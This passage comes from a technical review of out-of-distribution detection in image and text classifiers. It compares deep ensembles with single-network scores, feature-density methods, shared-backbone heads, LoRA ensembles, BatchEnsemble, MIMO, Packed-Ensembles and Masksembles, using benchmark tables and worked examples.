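AugMix and ASH together improved near-OOD detection by 6.1 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. AugMix also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. In the *probly* benchmark, ten ResNet-50s with the credal wrapper gained only 2.3 points on near-OOD images and 4.9 on far-OOD ones. The two benchmarks differ in training and in one of the far-OOD test sets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that, on ImageNet, improving the OOD score is a better first step than training an ensemble.

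It is hard to know which score to use. ASH was the best post-hoc score on ImageNet-1K but did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 75.3% and 78.5% against 88.0% and 90.7%. KNN did well on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K was only 71.1%, five points below MSP's. Zhang and colleagues also chose each score's settings using held-out OOD images. Someone without such images may choose badly, whereas averaging several networks seldom makes detection much worse.

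A post-hoc score can also be slow to compute at prediction time. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that MSP and ReAct added little to the time of an ordinary prediction. Others, including ASH and KNN, could increase it by orders of magnitude, far more than the fivefold increase from running five networks. These times partly reflect how the programs were written, so they need checking on the system that will run the detector.

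KNN also has to store the training images' features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature values per image, so all 1.2 million ImageNet training images take about 10 GB at four bytes per value. The weights of five ResNet-50s take about 0.5 GB.

Training with example outliers can produce larger gains, but only when the outliers are well chosen. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a set of unrelated images. In version 1.5 it reached 94.8% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 88.3% for CIFAR-100, the best results in the main table. In the first version, with a different set of outliers, the same method scored only 76.4% and 63.7%. Zhang and colleagues note that their outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, so the newer results probably overstate how well the method would detect inputs nobody anticipated.

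Pre-training can help too. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with DINOv2, which has the same ViT-Base design but learned from a large collection of unlabelled images. With a simple classifier fitted to its features, DINOv2 did better in every detection test and was more accurate. The pre-training took a great deal of computation, but somebody who downloads the network doesn't have to repeat it.

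### Feature density

Feature-density methods compare an input directly with the training data, using the features that one network computes just before its output layer. Mukhoti and colleagues' version, called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), works as follows:

1. Train one classifier in nearly the usual way, with the two constraints on its architecture described below.
2. Run the training images through it once. For each class y, record the mean and covariance of the feature vectors z, which define a Gaussian distribution q(z|y).
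3. For a new image, compute the density q(z) = Σᵧ q(z|y) q(y), where q(y) is the share of training images in class y.
4. Flag the image as OOD if the density is low. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the image is ambiguous between known classes.

Suppose an image has a single feature, z, which is normally distributed in each of two equally common classes, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is 0.20 at z = 2, 0.054 at z = 0 and about 10⁻¹⁵ at z = 10. A classifier fitted to these classes gives each a probability of 50% at z = 0 but gives the second class almost 100% at z = 10. Entropy would therefore flag the ambiguous image at 0 and miss the distant one at 10, which is easy to detect by its low density.

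This works only if unfamiliar images get unfamiliar features. A network may instead map them to the same features as a known class, a failure called feature collapse. In Li and colleagues' test, for example, the network gave dogs nearly the same features as cats.

DDU tries to prevent collapse by making distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

K₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

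Here f(x) is the feature vector of input x, d measures distance, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features.

The two constraints in step 1 encourage this. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how far g can stretch distances. If g never multiplies a distance by more than 0.5, the whole layer multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

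Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with five-network ensembles, using large Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks and averaging over 25 runs. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Trained on | OOD test set | One network, entropy | One network, DDU | Five networks, entropy | Five networks, mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
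| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

DDU matched or beat the ensemble on every pair of datasets except CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where detection with the ensemble's entropy was 0.8 points better. The ensemble again classified more accurately, reaching 82.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with 81.0% for the DDU network.

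DDU adds almost no time to a prediction. In a test where networks labelled every pixel of a photograph, DDU took 264 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 275 for an ordinary network and 876 for an ensemble of three.

DDU's success depends heavily on the architecture. On ImageNet-O, DDU reached 71.3% with one ResNet-50, while the best score from an ensemble of three reached 62.4%. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached 54.3% and the ensemble reached 60.6%. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as evidence that the constraints on features matter.

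ImageNet-O also favours DDU, because density does not depend on the classifier's misplaced confidence in these images. On ordinary near-OOD images for ImageNet, however, DDU was almost ten points worse in the *probly* benchmark than a single network's usual score. DDU is a good replacement for an ensemble on CIFAR images, but not a dependable one on ImageNet.

### Probability ranges from one network

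The credal wrapper computes its OOD score from the range of probabilities that several networks give each class. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* gets such ranges from a single trained network by finding how far its predictions could move and still fit the training data reasonably well.

The method adds a constant t to the logit of one class for all training images, which makes the network fit the training labels worse. It raises t, and separately lowers it, until the likelihood of those labels falls to a chosen fraction α of its original value. The two limits on t then give the lowest and highest plausible probability of that class for any new image. With K classes, this takes 2K small optimisations and no retraining.

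If a network gives a class probability p, the shifted probability is

p·eᵗ / (p·eᵗ + 1 − p)

With limits of −0.5 and 0.5, a probability of 0.5 becomes a range from 0.38 to 0.62, while 0.999 becomes a range from 0.998 to 0.999. The OOD score is then the difference between two entropies, as in the credal wrapper.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this score detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 88.5%. An ensemble method reached 94.3% with five networks and 95.3% with ten. Using five networks halved the share of wrongly ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, from 11.5% to 5.7%, although the paper describes the ensembles' advantage in detection as slight.

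The formula suggests why the single network falls short. The limits on t are the same for every new image, so the ranges depend only on the probabilities the network already gives. If it gives one class a probability near 1 for an unfamiliar image, the ranges are narrow and the score is low. An ensemble can correct such a mistake because its other members may predict something else.

The method's main advantage is that it works where an ensemble is impractical. The paper applies it to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and to TabPFN, a model for tables of data. Few users could train either model even once.

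### Scores and ensembles together

Each member of an ensemble can also use better scores and better training, so these are not strict alternatives to an ensemble. Yang and colleagues point out that post-hoc scores can also be used with networks trained by special methods. Averaging across members improved detection with the energy score in Xia and Bouganis's tests, and with the Mahalanobis score, a close relative of feature density, in Fang and colleagues' tests.

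A fair comparison therefore uses the same score and training for the single network and the ensemble. Many published studies instead compare a single network using a new score with an ensemble using entropy or mutual information, which credits the single network with an improvement that the ensemble could share. How much the ensemble would gain from such methods is uncertain, because PixMix and KNN may already correct some of the errors that averaging would remove, and neither version of OpenOOD tests them on an ensemble.

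## What is lost when the members share one feature extractor?

An ensemble needs much less computation when its members share most of their layers, but the members lose their independence. In a shared-backbone ensemble, one network body (the backbone) turns an image into a list of features, and several small classifiers (the heads) each turn those features into class probabilities. The backbone runs once per image, so extra heads add very little computation. However, all the heads depend on the same features, and ordinary training leaves the heads nearly identical. Newer methods restore some of the disagreement between heads, though on several tests the resulting ensemble detects out-of-distribution inputs no better than a good score from one network.

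### Where the members branch

Lee and colleagues, whose bagging experiments appear above, also studied TreeNets, networks that share their first layers and then split into separate branches. If the shared layers account for a fraction s of one network's computation, M members take s + M(1 − s) times as much computation as one network. Five members take 3 times as much if they share half of the computation, and 1.2 times as much if they share 95%.

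The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for five CaffeNet members, by how many of the five convolutional layers they share:

| Shared convolutional layers | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (separate networks) | 59.5 |
| 1 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 58.4 |
| 4 | 57.7 |
| All 5 | 55.3 |
| One network | 56.8 |

Sharing one or two layers did not reduce accuracy, but sharing all five made the ensemble less accurate than a single network. With another design, Network in Network, sharing improved accuracy at every branching point. Four separate networks together reached 64.1%, and the branched versions reached 65.5% to 65.7%. Each branch was also 2 to 3 points more accurate than a separately trained member. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers learn slightly better features when they receive error signals from several branches. Branches that share layers have to train together, because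 each update to the shared layers combines the gradients from all of them.

These are accuracies on familiar images. Sharing is riskier when the images are unfamiliar.

### Why the heads agree on unfamiliar images

The main objection to sharing a backbone takes four steps:

1. The backbone turns an image x into features f(x), and head m computes its logits as Wₘf(x) + bₘ.
2. Suppose an unfamiliar image x′ gets the same features as a familiar image x. Each head then gives x′ exactly the logits it gives x.
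3. Training has made every head confident about x, so every head is equally confident about x′.
4. MSP, entropy and mutual information are therefore the same for both images, and no threshold can separate them.

If the shared extractor maps an out-of-distribution input to the same features as an in-distribution input, every head gives both inputs the same logits. Adding heads therefore cannot separate the two inputs, however different the heads are. DDU tries to prevent this problem, which is called feature collapse. If the features are close but not identical, each head's logits for the two inputs can differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the features.

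Separate networks have separate features, so they may not all fail on the same image. Suppose each backbone maps 30% of unfamiliar images onto familiar features. With one shared backbone, all the heads fail on 30% of these images. With five backbones that fail independently, all five fail together on 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%. Real ensembles fall in between, because separately trained networks share many errors.

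In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) give evidence that the features matter more than the heads. They trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, froze the backbones and fitted 32 linear heads to each. Replacing a small convolutional network with a more accurate Wide ResNet raised the AUROC of the heads' mutual information from 64.6% to 74.6% on the other five classes, and from 69.7% to 84.5% on SVHN. Forcing the heads' weight vectors to point in different directions changed the AUROC by at most 2.5 points on either backbone.

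Heads can also agree because training leads them to the same solution. For a linear head on frozen features, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so different starting weights can't lead to separate minima. With a small penalty on large weights, there is exactly one best solution. The loss of a full network, by contrast, has many minima.

In Gillis and Spadon's experiments, the ordinary heads' weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96. A similar lack of diversity among the heads may explain why the shared-backbone ensemble in the *probly* benchmark did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

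### Heads that specialise

An older remedy is to train each head on different examples. Lee and colleagues tried an extreme version with four separate CIFAR-10 networks, training only the network with the lowest loss on each image. The networks came to specialize in different classes. For 93.1% of test images, at least one network was right, but each alone was only 19% to 27% accurate. Their averaged prediction was 28.4% accurate, compared with 80.7% for an ordinary ensemble. Averaging fails with this kind of diversity because most members have not learned to recognize most classes.

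Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a milder version. The head with the lowest loss gets most of the gradient, and the others get a small share. They trained the networks to tell normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer that had spread there, then tested whether they flagged lymphoma, a different cancer. The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty:

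| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR@95 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 84.2 (77.5–91.3) | 45.2 (25.1–65.4) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.3 (81.5–94.1) | 48.3 (26.9–68.2) |
| Ten separate networks | 86.8 (79.9–92.9) | 43.4 (24.0–62.5) |
| Ten specialised heads | 91.7 (86.3–96.5) | 28.9 (12.0–46.2) |

The multi-head network did best on both measures, but the ranges overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a later evaluation on lymph node slides with other kinds of shift, where the multi-head network had no obvious advantage.

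Specialisation can also leave "dead" heads, which rarely perform best on an example and so learn little. *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration* (2023) avoids this by giving each head a different loss function, so that every head learns throughout training.

### Decorrelating the heads' activations

Gillis and Spadon's own remedy acts on what the heads compute. Each head first turns the shared features into a short list of activations and then classifies from those. Let C be the covariance matrix of all K heads' activations over a batch of images, with D activations per head. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a multiple of

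(1/KD) · ‖C − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when every activation has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. For two heads with one activation each, both with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives a penalty of (0.81 + 0.81)/2 = 0.81.

Constraining the heads' weights to differ can fail to make their functions differ, because the next layer can undo the difference. On handwritten digits, heads with different weights still computed almost the same functions. Using a covariance penalty instead made the functions clearly different and raised the AUROC for unknown digits from 88.8% to 94.4%.

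The next table compares detectors built on one frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD score for the three sets of heads is mutual information.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP of the original classifier | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| KNN | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| 32 ordinary heads | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| 32 heads with different weight directions | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| 32 heads with the covariance penalty | 85.8 | 91.2 |

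The penalty clearly improved the heads, but only to the level of MSP, which needs no extra heads. The penalized heads had a worse FPR@95 than MSP on near-OOD images, at 66.3% against 53.1%. Gillis and Spadon acknowledge that KNN remains the better detector, and present the method as a way to recover an ensemble's diversity and calibration with little computation.

Diversity between heads does not by itself ensure good out-of-distribution detection. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the covariance penalty improved calibration and raised the variance between heads from 0.05 to 9.3 (in thousandths), compared with 22.1 for ten separate networks. But the AUROC on unknown classes was 59.1%, below the 64.4% of heads with different weight directions and the 66.6% of the separate networks. Gillis and Spadon attribute this to the weak backbone, which fits the feature-collapse argument that disagreement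 helps only if the features distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Too strong a penalty can also hurt detection. On the ResNet-18, raising its weight from 0.5 to 4 cut the near-OOD AUROC from 85.8% to 76.5%. Adversarial training of the backbone again made detection worse. Three adversarially trained Wide ResNets gave AUROCs of 89.3% to 91.9% on SVHN with the penalty, compared with 94.6% for an ordinarily trained one.

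### Training heads to disagree on blurred images

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses altered training images to make the heads disagree. It uses spiking networks, whose units exchange brief on-off signals and can save energy on special hardware. The goal is to run detectors on satellites and drones, where five full networks may be too many.

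The training images come from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. Each backbone stays frozen while its five heads train. In every batch, the program blurs about 30% of the images. The heads learn the correct labels on the clear images, and on the blurred ones they learn to disagree:

loss = cross-entropy on clear images − 0.3 × mutual information on blurred images

Blur was chosen after a test on five separately trained networks. Their mutual information rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.288 under strong blur, a larger rise than under milder changes such as rotation. The heads therefore learn to disagree on images where separate networks already disagree.

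A backbone has about 12.5 million weights and a head about 0.1 million, so five heads add about 4% to the backbone's size. The table gives storage relative to one network, and AUROC in percent, using MSP, for two other collections of aerial photographs.

| Ensemble | Storage | Spikformer, UCM | Spikformer, AID | ResNet19, UCM | ResNet19, AID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
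| One backbone, five heads | 1.04 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Five separate networks | 5 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Three backbones, five heads each | 3.12 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

With Spikformer, a transformer, one backbone with five heads matched five separate networks. With ResNet19, a convolutional network, the heads gave only about a third of the separate networks' gain. Three backbones with five heads each did best in every column. Part of that advantage comes from the extra heads and backbones, since the same arrangement with ordinary heads, trained without disagreement, reached 95.1% and 96.0% for Spikformer. Disagreement training added 2.0 and 1.3 points to those figures, and less than one point for ResNet19.

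Two other results in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* weaken the case for a single backbone. A Mahalanobis score from one Spikformer with no extra heads reached 95.1% and 95.2%, although it did badly with ResNet19. The second result comes from satellite images whose classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's. With mutual information as the score and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, one backbone with five heads wrongly accepted 47% to 50% of the satellite images, while five separate networks accepted 31% to 35%.

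The aerial collections differ from EuroSAT in resolution as well as content, so some of the gain may come from the detector responding to sharpness. As with Everett and colleagues' disagreement-based training, the detector could then raise false alarms on slightly altered images of known classes, in this case images blurred by poor focus or haze.

### Changing one layer and repairing the next

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, makes an ensemble out of a finished network without training any heads. Each member is a copy of the network with two neighbouring layers changed:

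1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer.
2. Run a sample of training images through the altered layer.
3. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on those images match the original network's as closely as possible.
4. Repeat with new random changes for each member, and average the members' predictions.

For example, suppose a hidden unit computes a and the next layer passes it on unchanged. Suppose also that another quantity, b, always equals a on familiar images. A random change in one member makes the unit compute a + 0.5b instead. On familiar images this equals 1.5a, so the refitted next layer multiplies it by 2/3 to recover a. In another member, the unit computes a − 0.5b, which equals 0.5a on familiar images, so the refitted layer multiplies it by 2.

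All the members give the same output on familiar images, which have a = b. On an unfamiliar image with a = 1 and b = −1, the original network gives 1 and the two members give 0.33 and 3. But if an unfamiliar image also has a = b, every member gives the same output. Comparing the members' outputs therefore can't detect an unfamiliar image if the layers before the change have collapsed its features onto those of familiar images.

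Fort and colleagues found that random changes to one trained network give members that behave much like the original. The repair step seems to be what makes the difference here, because it allows much larger changes without damaging predictions on familiar images. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three trained networks, were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD FPR@95 (%) |
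| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five separate networks | 96.6 | 91.1 | 94.6 | 40.4 |
| Perturb and Correct | 95.6 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 33.1 |

This is the strongest result against separate training from the three 2026 methods, because it compares detection directly with a deep ensemble on a standard benchmark. The separate networks were still more accurate, as in the comparisons with better scores and training.

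Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and making the members added at most about 100 seconds. Training five separate networks would take about 40,000 seconds. But predicting with 50 members, the number used in the timing comparison, took about as long as predicting with 50 separate networks. The members can avoid some of this work when the changed layers come late in the network, because they can share the computation for all earlier layers.

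On ImageNet, Quint randomly changed the last block of a vision transformer and used 20 members. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 73.5% with MSP on the original network to 76.5%, and far-OOD AUROC rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. Without the repair, the same random changes gave 72.5% and 84.4%, both below the MSP results. A Mahalanobis score from the original network did better than both versions of the ensemble, at 78.8% and 92.6%.

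The method also had the best AUROC for flagging unfamiliar behaviour in 9 of 11 simulated robot environments. But in a separate set of runs, its AUROC on a humanoid robot was 34%, well below chance, so matching the original network on familiar data does not ensure disagreement elsewhere.

### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network

In many ensembles, the members have similar features even though they share no layers. This is because members are often fine-tuned for the task from the same network, which was pretrained on a large collection of images or text. Each member has its own weights, but they all start with identical features, and fine-tuning usually changes those features only a little.

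*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) identifies three things that can make members fine-tuned from the same BERT language model differ: the random starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the training data, and dropout. In practice, the fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones, so averaging the members' predictions brings only a marginal gain.

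Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured what this costs. They fine-tuned ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks, either all from one pretrained network or each from its own. Every pretraining run used ImageNet, with labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Pretraining | Task | One pretrained network | Five pretrained networks |
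| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Supervised | SUN-397 (scenes) | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 (scenes) | 65.8 | 67.0 |

Separate pretraining was better in every comparison, most clearly on the hardest task. Members that started from the same pretrained network ended up in the same valley of the loss landscape, where moving in a straight line from one member's weights to another's caused no significant drop in accuracy.

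Sadrtdinov and colleagues developed StarSSE to get more variety from one pretrained network. It fine-tunes one member in the usual way, then trains each of the others from that member, restarting the learning rate at a higher value. With supervised pretraining, this raised accuracy on SUN-397 from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% reached with separately pretrained members. On CIFAR-10 it made the ensemble slightly worse. Pushing members out of the low-loss region they shared made them lose the benefits of pretraining, which worsened the ensemble. They conclude that existing methods cannot fully make up for the lack of separate pretraining.

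*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) also found that when the task has little data, ensembles work better if their members differ in pretraining than if they differ in fine-tuning. The pretrained networks differed in random seed, size, or which part of the large pretraining dataset they had learned from.

Random variation in pretraining can have much larger effects than these accuracies suggest. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after identical fine-tuning their accuracy on a test of generalisation ranged from 7% to 50%. When seven of the models were each fine-tuned with 14 seeds, the fine-tuning seed mattered far less than the pretraining seed for most of them. Five members fine-tuned from one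 pretrained network that generalises poorly would therefore tend to share this weakness, and their agreement would not reveal it.

These studies all measure accuracy or generalisation rather than OOD detection, but they suggest why the pretrained ensembles in earlier comparisons gained so little, such as the 16 vision transformers that detected SVHN no better than a single one did. Someone who can download several independently pretrained networks of similar quality can get the extra variety without doing the pretraining themselves.

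### LoRA ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large network by adding a small correction to some of its weight matrices and leaving the original weights frozen. Mühlematter and colleagues turned this into an ensemble by giving each member its own corrections. Where the pretrained network multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, member m multiplies it by

W₀ + BₘAₘ

If W₀ is k × d, then Bₘ is k × r and Aₘ is r × d, where the rank r is small. A 768 × 768 W₀ has 589,824 weights, while Bₘ and Aₘ with r = 8 have 12,288 together, or 2.1% as many.

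A standard vision transformer of the size Mühlematter and colleagues used has 12 blocks with four such matrices each, so each member adds about 590,000 weights. Sixteen members add 9.4 million to the shared 87 million, compared with about 1,390 million for 16 full networks. This agrees with the 14-fold saving they report. Their ensemble also used a ninth of the memory of the full networks and was more than five times as fast when classifying one image at a time. Training took about as long as training the full networks one after another.

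In a LoRA ensemble, the corrections act inside every transformer block, so each member computes its own features. In principle, this makes the ensemble less vulnerable to feature collapse than heads on one backbone, because an image that one member maps onto familiar features may get different features from another. The members still share the pretrained weights and any gaps left by pretraining.

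The table gives results on familiar images, with 16 members in each ensemble. HAM10000 is a set of skin-lesion photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 calibration error | HAM10000 accuracy (%) | HAM10000 calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network, full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 0.145 | 84.1 | 0.139 |
| One network, LoRA | 79.6 | 0.014 | 83.2 | 0.085 |
| Full fine-tuned ensemble | 79.8 | 0.100 | 85.8 | 0.105 |
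| LoRA ensemble | 82.5 | 0.035 | 88.0 | 0.037 |

On CIFAR-100, the LoRA ensemble's lead comes from LoRA itself, which improved a single network by 3.0 points. Averaging added 2.9 points with LoRA and 3.2 without it. On HAM10000, averaging added 4.8 points with LoRA and only 1.7 without it, which suggests that the LoRA members made more varied errors there. An ensemble that shared everything except the last layer reached 73.4% on CIFAR-100, less than a single fully fine-tuned network. Mühlematter and colleagues attribute this to too few trainable weights.

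*ST-LoRA* (2026) also reduces the computation needed for training by saving several sets of corrections during one run, as a snapshot ensemble does. It labels regions of agricultural images.

Other methods fit a probability distribution over the LoRA corrections instead of training several sets of them. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) does this and uses mutual information to detect text from a different task. The AUROC was 79% to 81% for models trained to judge sentiment and 83% to 90% for one trained to sort news articles. These results are modest, since news articles and opinionated sentences are easy to tell apart.

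Disagreement may again be the weaker signal. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) splits the uncertainty of a related method into disagreement between sampled models and the models' own uncertainty. Both were higher on unfamiliar text, but the models' own uncertainty distinguished it better from familiar text, as Xia and Bouganis found for photographs.

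## Can members share weights in every layer and still disagree?

Members can share almost all of their weights and still disagree, although in some experiments they end up nearly identical. BatchEnsemble, the best-known method, matched separately trained networks in some studies and behaved like a single network in others. These results may differ partly because of the starting values of the few weights that its members do not share. MIMO, Packed-Ensembles and Masksembles also store several members in about the space of one network. Packed-Ensembles has the best detection results of the four, but its members are small separate networks that share no weights.

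### How BatchEnsemble works

A LoRA ensemble adds a small correction to each shared weight matrix, while BatchEnsemble multiplies the matrix by one. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave each member two vectors of its own in every layer. For member i, the vector rᵢ has one entry per input of the layer, and sᵢ has one entry per output. The member's weight matrix is

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

Here W is the matrix that all members share, rᵢsᵢᵀ is the outer product of the two vectors, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The weight from input j to output k is therefore the shared weight times entry j of rᵢ times entry k of sᵢ. An outer product has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row.

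For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have shared weights of 1 and 2 from the first input and 3 and 4 from the second. A member whose vectors contain only ones uses these weights unchanged, so it turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 6). Another member has r = (1, −1) and s = (1, 1), which reverses the sign of both weights from the second input, so it turns the same input into (−2, −2).

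Instead of building the second member's matrix, the program can multiply the input by r, apply the shared matrix and multiply the result by s, which gives the same answer.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. Four members with separate matrices need 1,048,576. BatchEnsemble uses one shared matrix and a pair of vectors for each member, so four members need 262,144 + 4 × (512 + 512) = 266,240 weights, 1.6% more than a single matrix. For a whole ResNet-32, Wen and colleagues report that four BatchEnsemble members need 10% more weights than one network, while four separate networks need 300% more.

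The vectors add proportionally more storage in narrow networks. For M members, they increase the number of weights in a layer with n inputs and n outputs by a fraction 2M/n. With ten members, the increase is 4% for a layer of width 512 and 63% for one of width 32.

### Less storage, but the same arithmetic

Sharing a matrix does not reduce the number of multiplications. After the first layer, each member has its own inputs, so the program must apply the shared matrix separately for each member. In the 512 × 512 layer, four members need 1,048,576 multiplications per image for the matrix, the same number as with four separate matrices, plus 4,096 for the vectors.

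*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports the time per image for a large Wide ResNet on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. One network took 0.632 milliseconds, four separate networks took 2.536 and a four-member BatchEnsemble took 2.552.

Wen and colleagues, however, report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. Both results are plausible, because BatchEnsemble can process all its members in one large batch, which saves time only if a single network would leave part of the chip idle.

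Training time depends on how many of the images each member sees per epoch. Wen and colleagues split each batch among four members, so each saw only a quarter of the images in an epoch, and they trained for 50% longer to compensate. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin and colleagues instead gave every image to every member. Training four members this way took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate ResNet-18s.

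### MIMO: several images through one network

MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", avoids most of the extra arithmetic. Havasi and colleagues changed only the first and last layers of an ordinary network:

1. The first layer takes M images at once instead of one.
2. The last layer has M heads, each of which predicts the class of one of the images.
3. During training, the program draws the M images independently, so the other images are no help to a head in classifying its own. The heads learn to ignore them.
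4. To classify a new image, the program feeds in M copies of it and averages the M predictions.

The members share every hidden layer, but most units in those layers serve only one member. Havasi and colleagues measured how much each unit's value changed when one of the input images changed, and found that almost every unit responded to only one image. The members disagreed about as often as separately trained networks did. Ordinary heads on a shared backbone, which all receive the same image, again made nearly identical predictions.

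MIMO adds about 13,000 weights to a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million, and its predictions take about 1% longer. But Havasi and colleagues repeated images within each batch and trained for more epochs, which brought the total training compute close to that of an ensemble of separately trained networks.

The members also share the network's limited capacity, so each becomes less accurate as their number grows. Performance peaked at two to four members. On CIFAR-100, three members reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network and 82.7% for four separate ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did not have enough capacity for two independent members. It performed better when both inputs were the same image 60% of the time, which lets members share features but makes them more alike.

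Havasi and colleagues tested MIMO on corrupted and shifted images, but not on new classes.

### Packed-Ensembles: small networks side by side

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) describes an ensemble of smaller members that run side by side as a single network. It uses grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to its own inputs. With one group per member, each member keeps its own weights and no information passes between members. They share only the program that runs them, so a GPU can process them together.

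The number α controls the members' width. Each member is α/M times as wide as the original network, so a layer of all M members has

M × (α/M)² = α²/M

times as many weights as the original layer. With four members and α = 2, each member is half as wide and the total is the same as for one network. With α = 4, the result is an ordinary deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues also split each member's layers into γ groups of their own, which divides the number of weights by γ.

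For the 512 × 512 layer, α = 2 gives four matrices of 256 × 256, or 262,144 weights in total. Setting γ = 2 halves this to 131,072. Four packed ResNet-18 members together had 8.2 million weights and needed slightly less arithmetic than one ordinary ResNet-18, which had 11.2 million weights.

Four half-width networks also compete well with BatchEnsemble. In Havasi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, both reached 81.5% accuracy with about the same storage, but the half-width networks took a third as long per prediction. Wen and colleagues found BatchEnsemble better than four small networks, 80.3% against 79.1%, but they made the small networks shallower instead of narrower.

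### Masksembles: fixed sets of units

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues argue in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) that Monte Carlo dropout's predictions are too similar because it switches off a new random set of units on every pass, so every unit has to work with every possible combination of the others. Masksembles fixes the sets before training, using masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that keep some units and switch off the rest. Each mask defines one member.

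During training, the program chooses one of the masks at random for each image. To make a prediction, it runs the network once with each mask and averages the results. Two members share a weight only if both masks keep the two units it connects.

A number S sets how much the masks overlap. Each mask keeps about a fraction 1/S of the units, so two masks have about 1/S² of the units in common and together cover 2/S − 1/S². The shared part is therefore

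(1/S²) / (2/S − 1/S²) = 1/(2S − 1)

of all the units that either mask keeps. With S = 1, every mask keeps every unit and the members are identical. With S = 2, they share a third of their units. As S grows, the overlap approaches zero and Masksembles becomes an ensemble of separate networks. With a very large number of masks, it becomes Monte Carlo dropout.

The masks themselves take almost no storage, but the network needs a full pass for each one.

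### Detection results side by side

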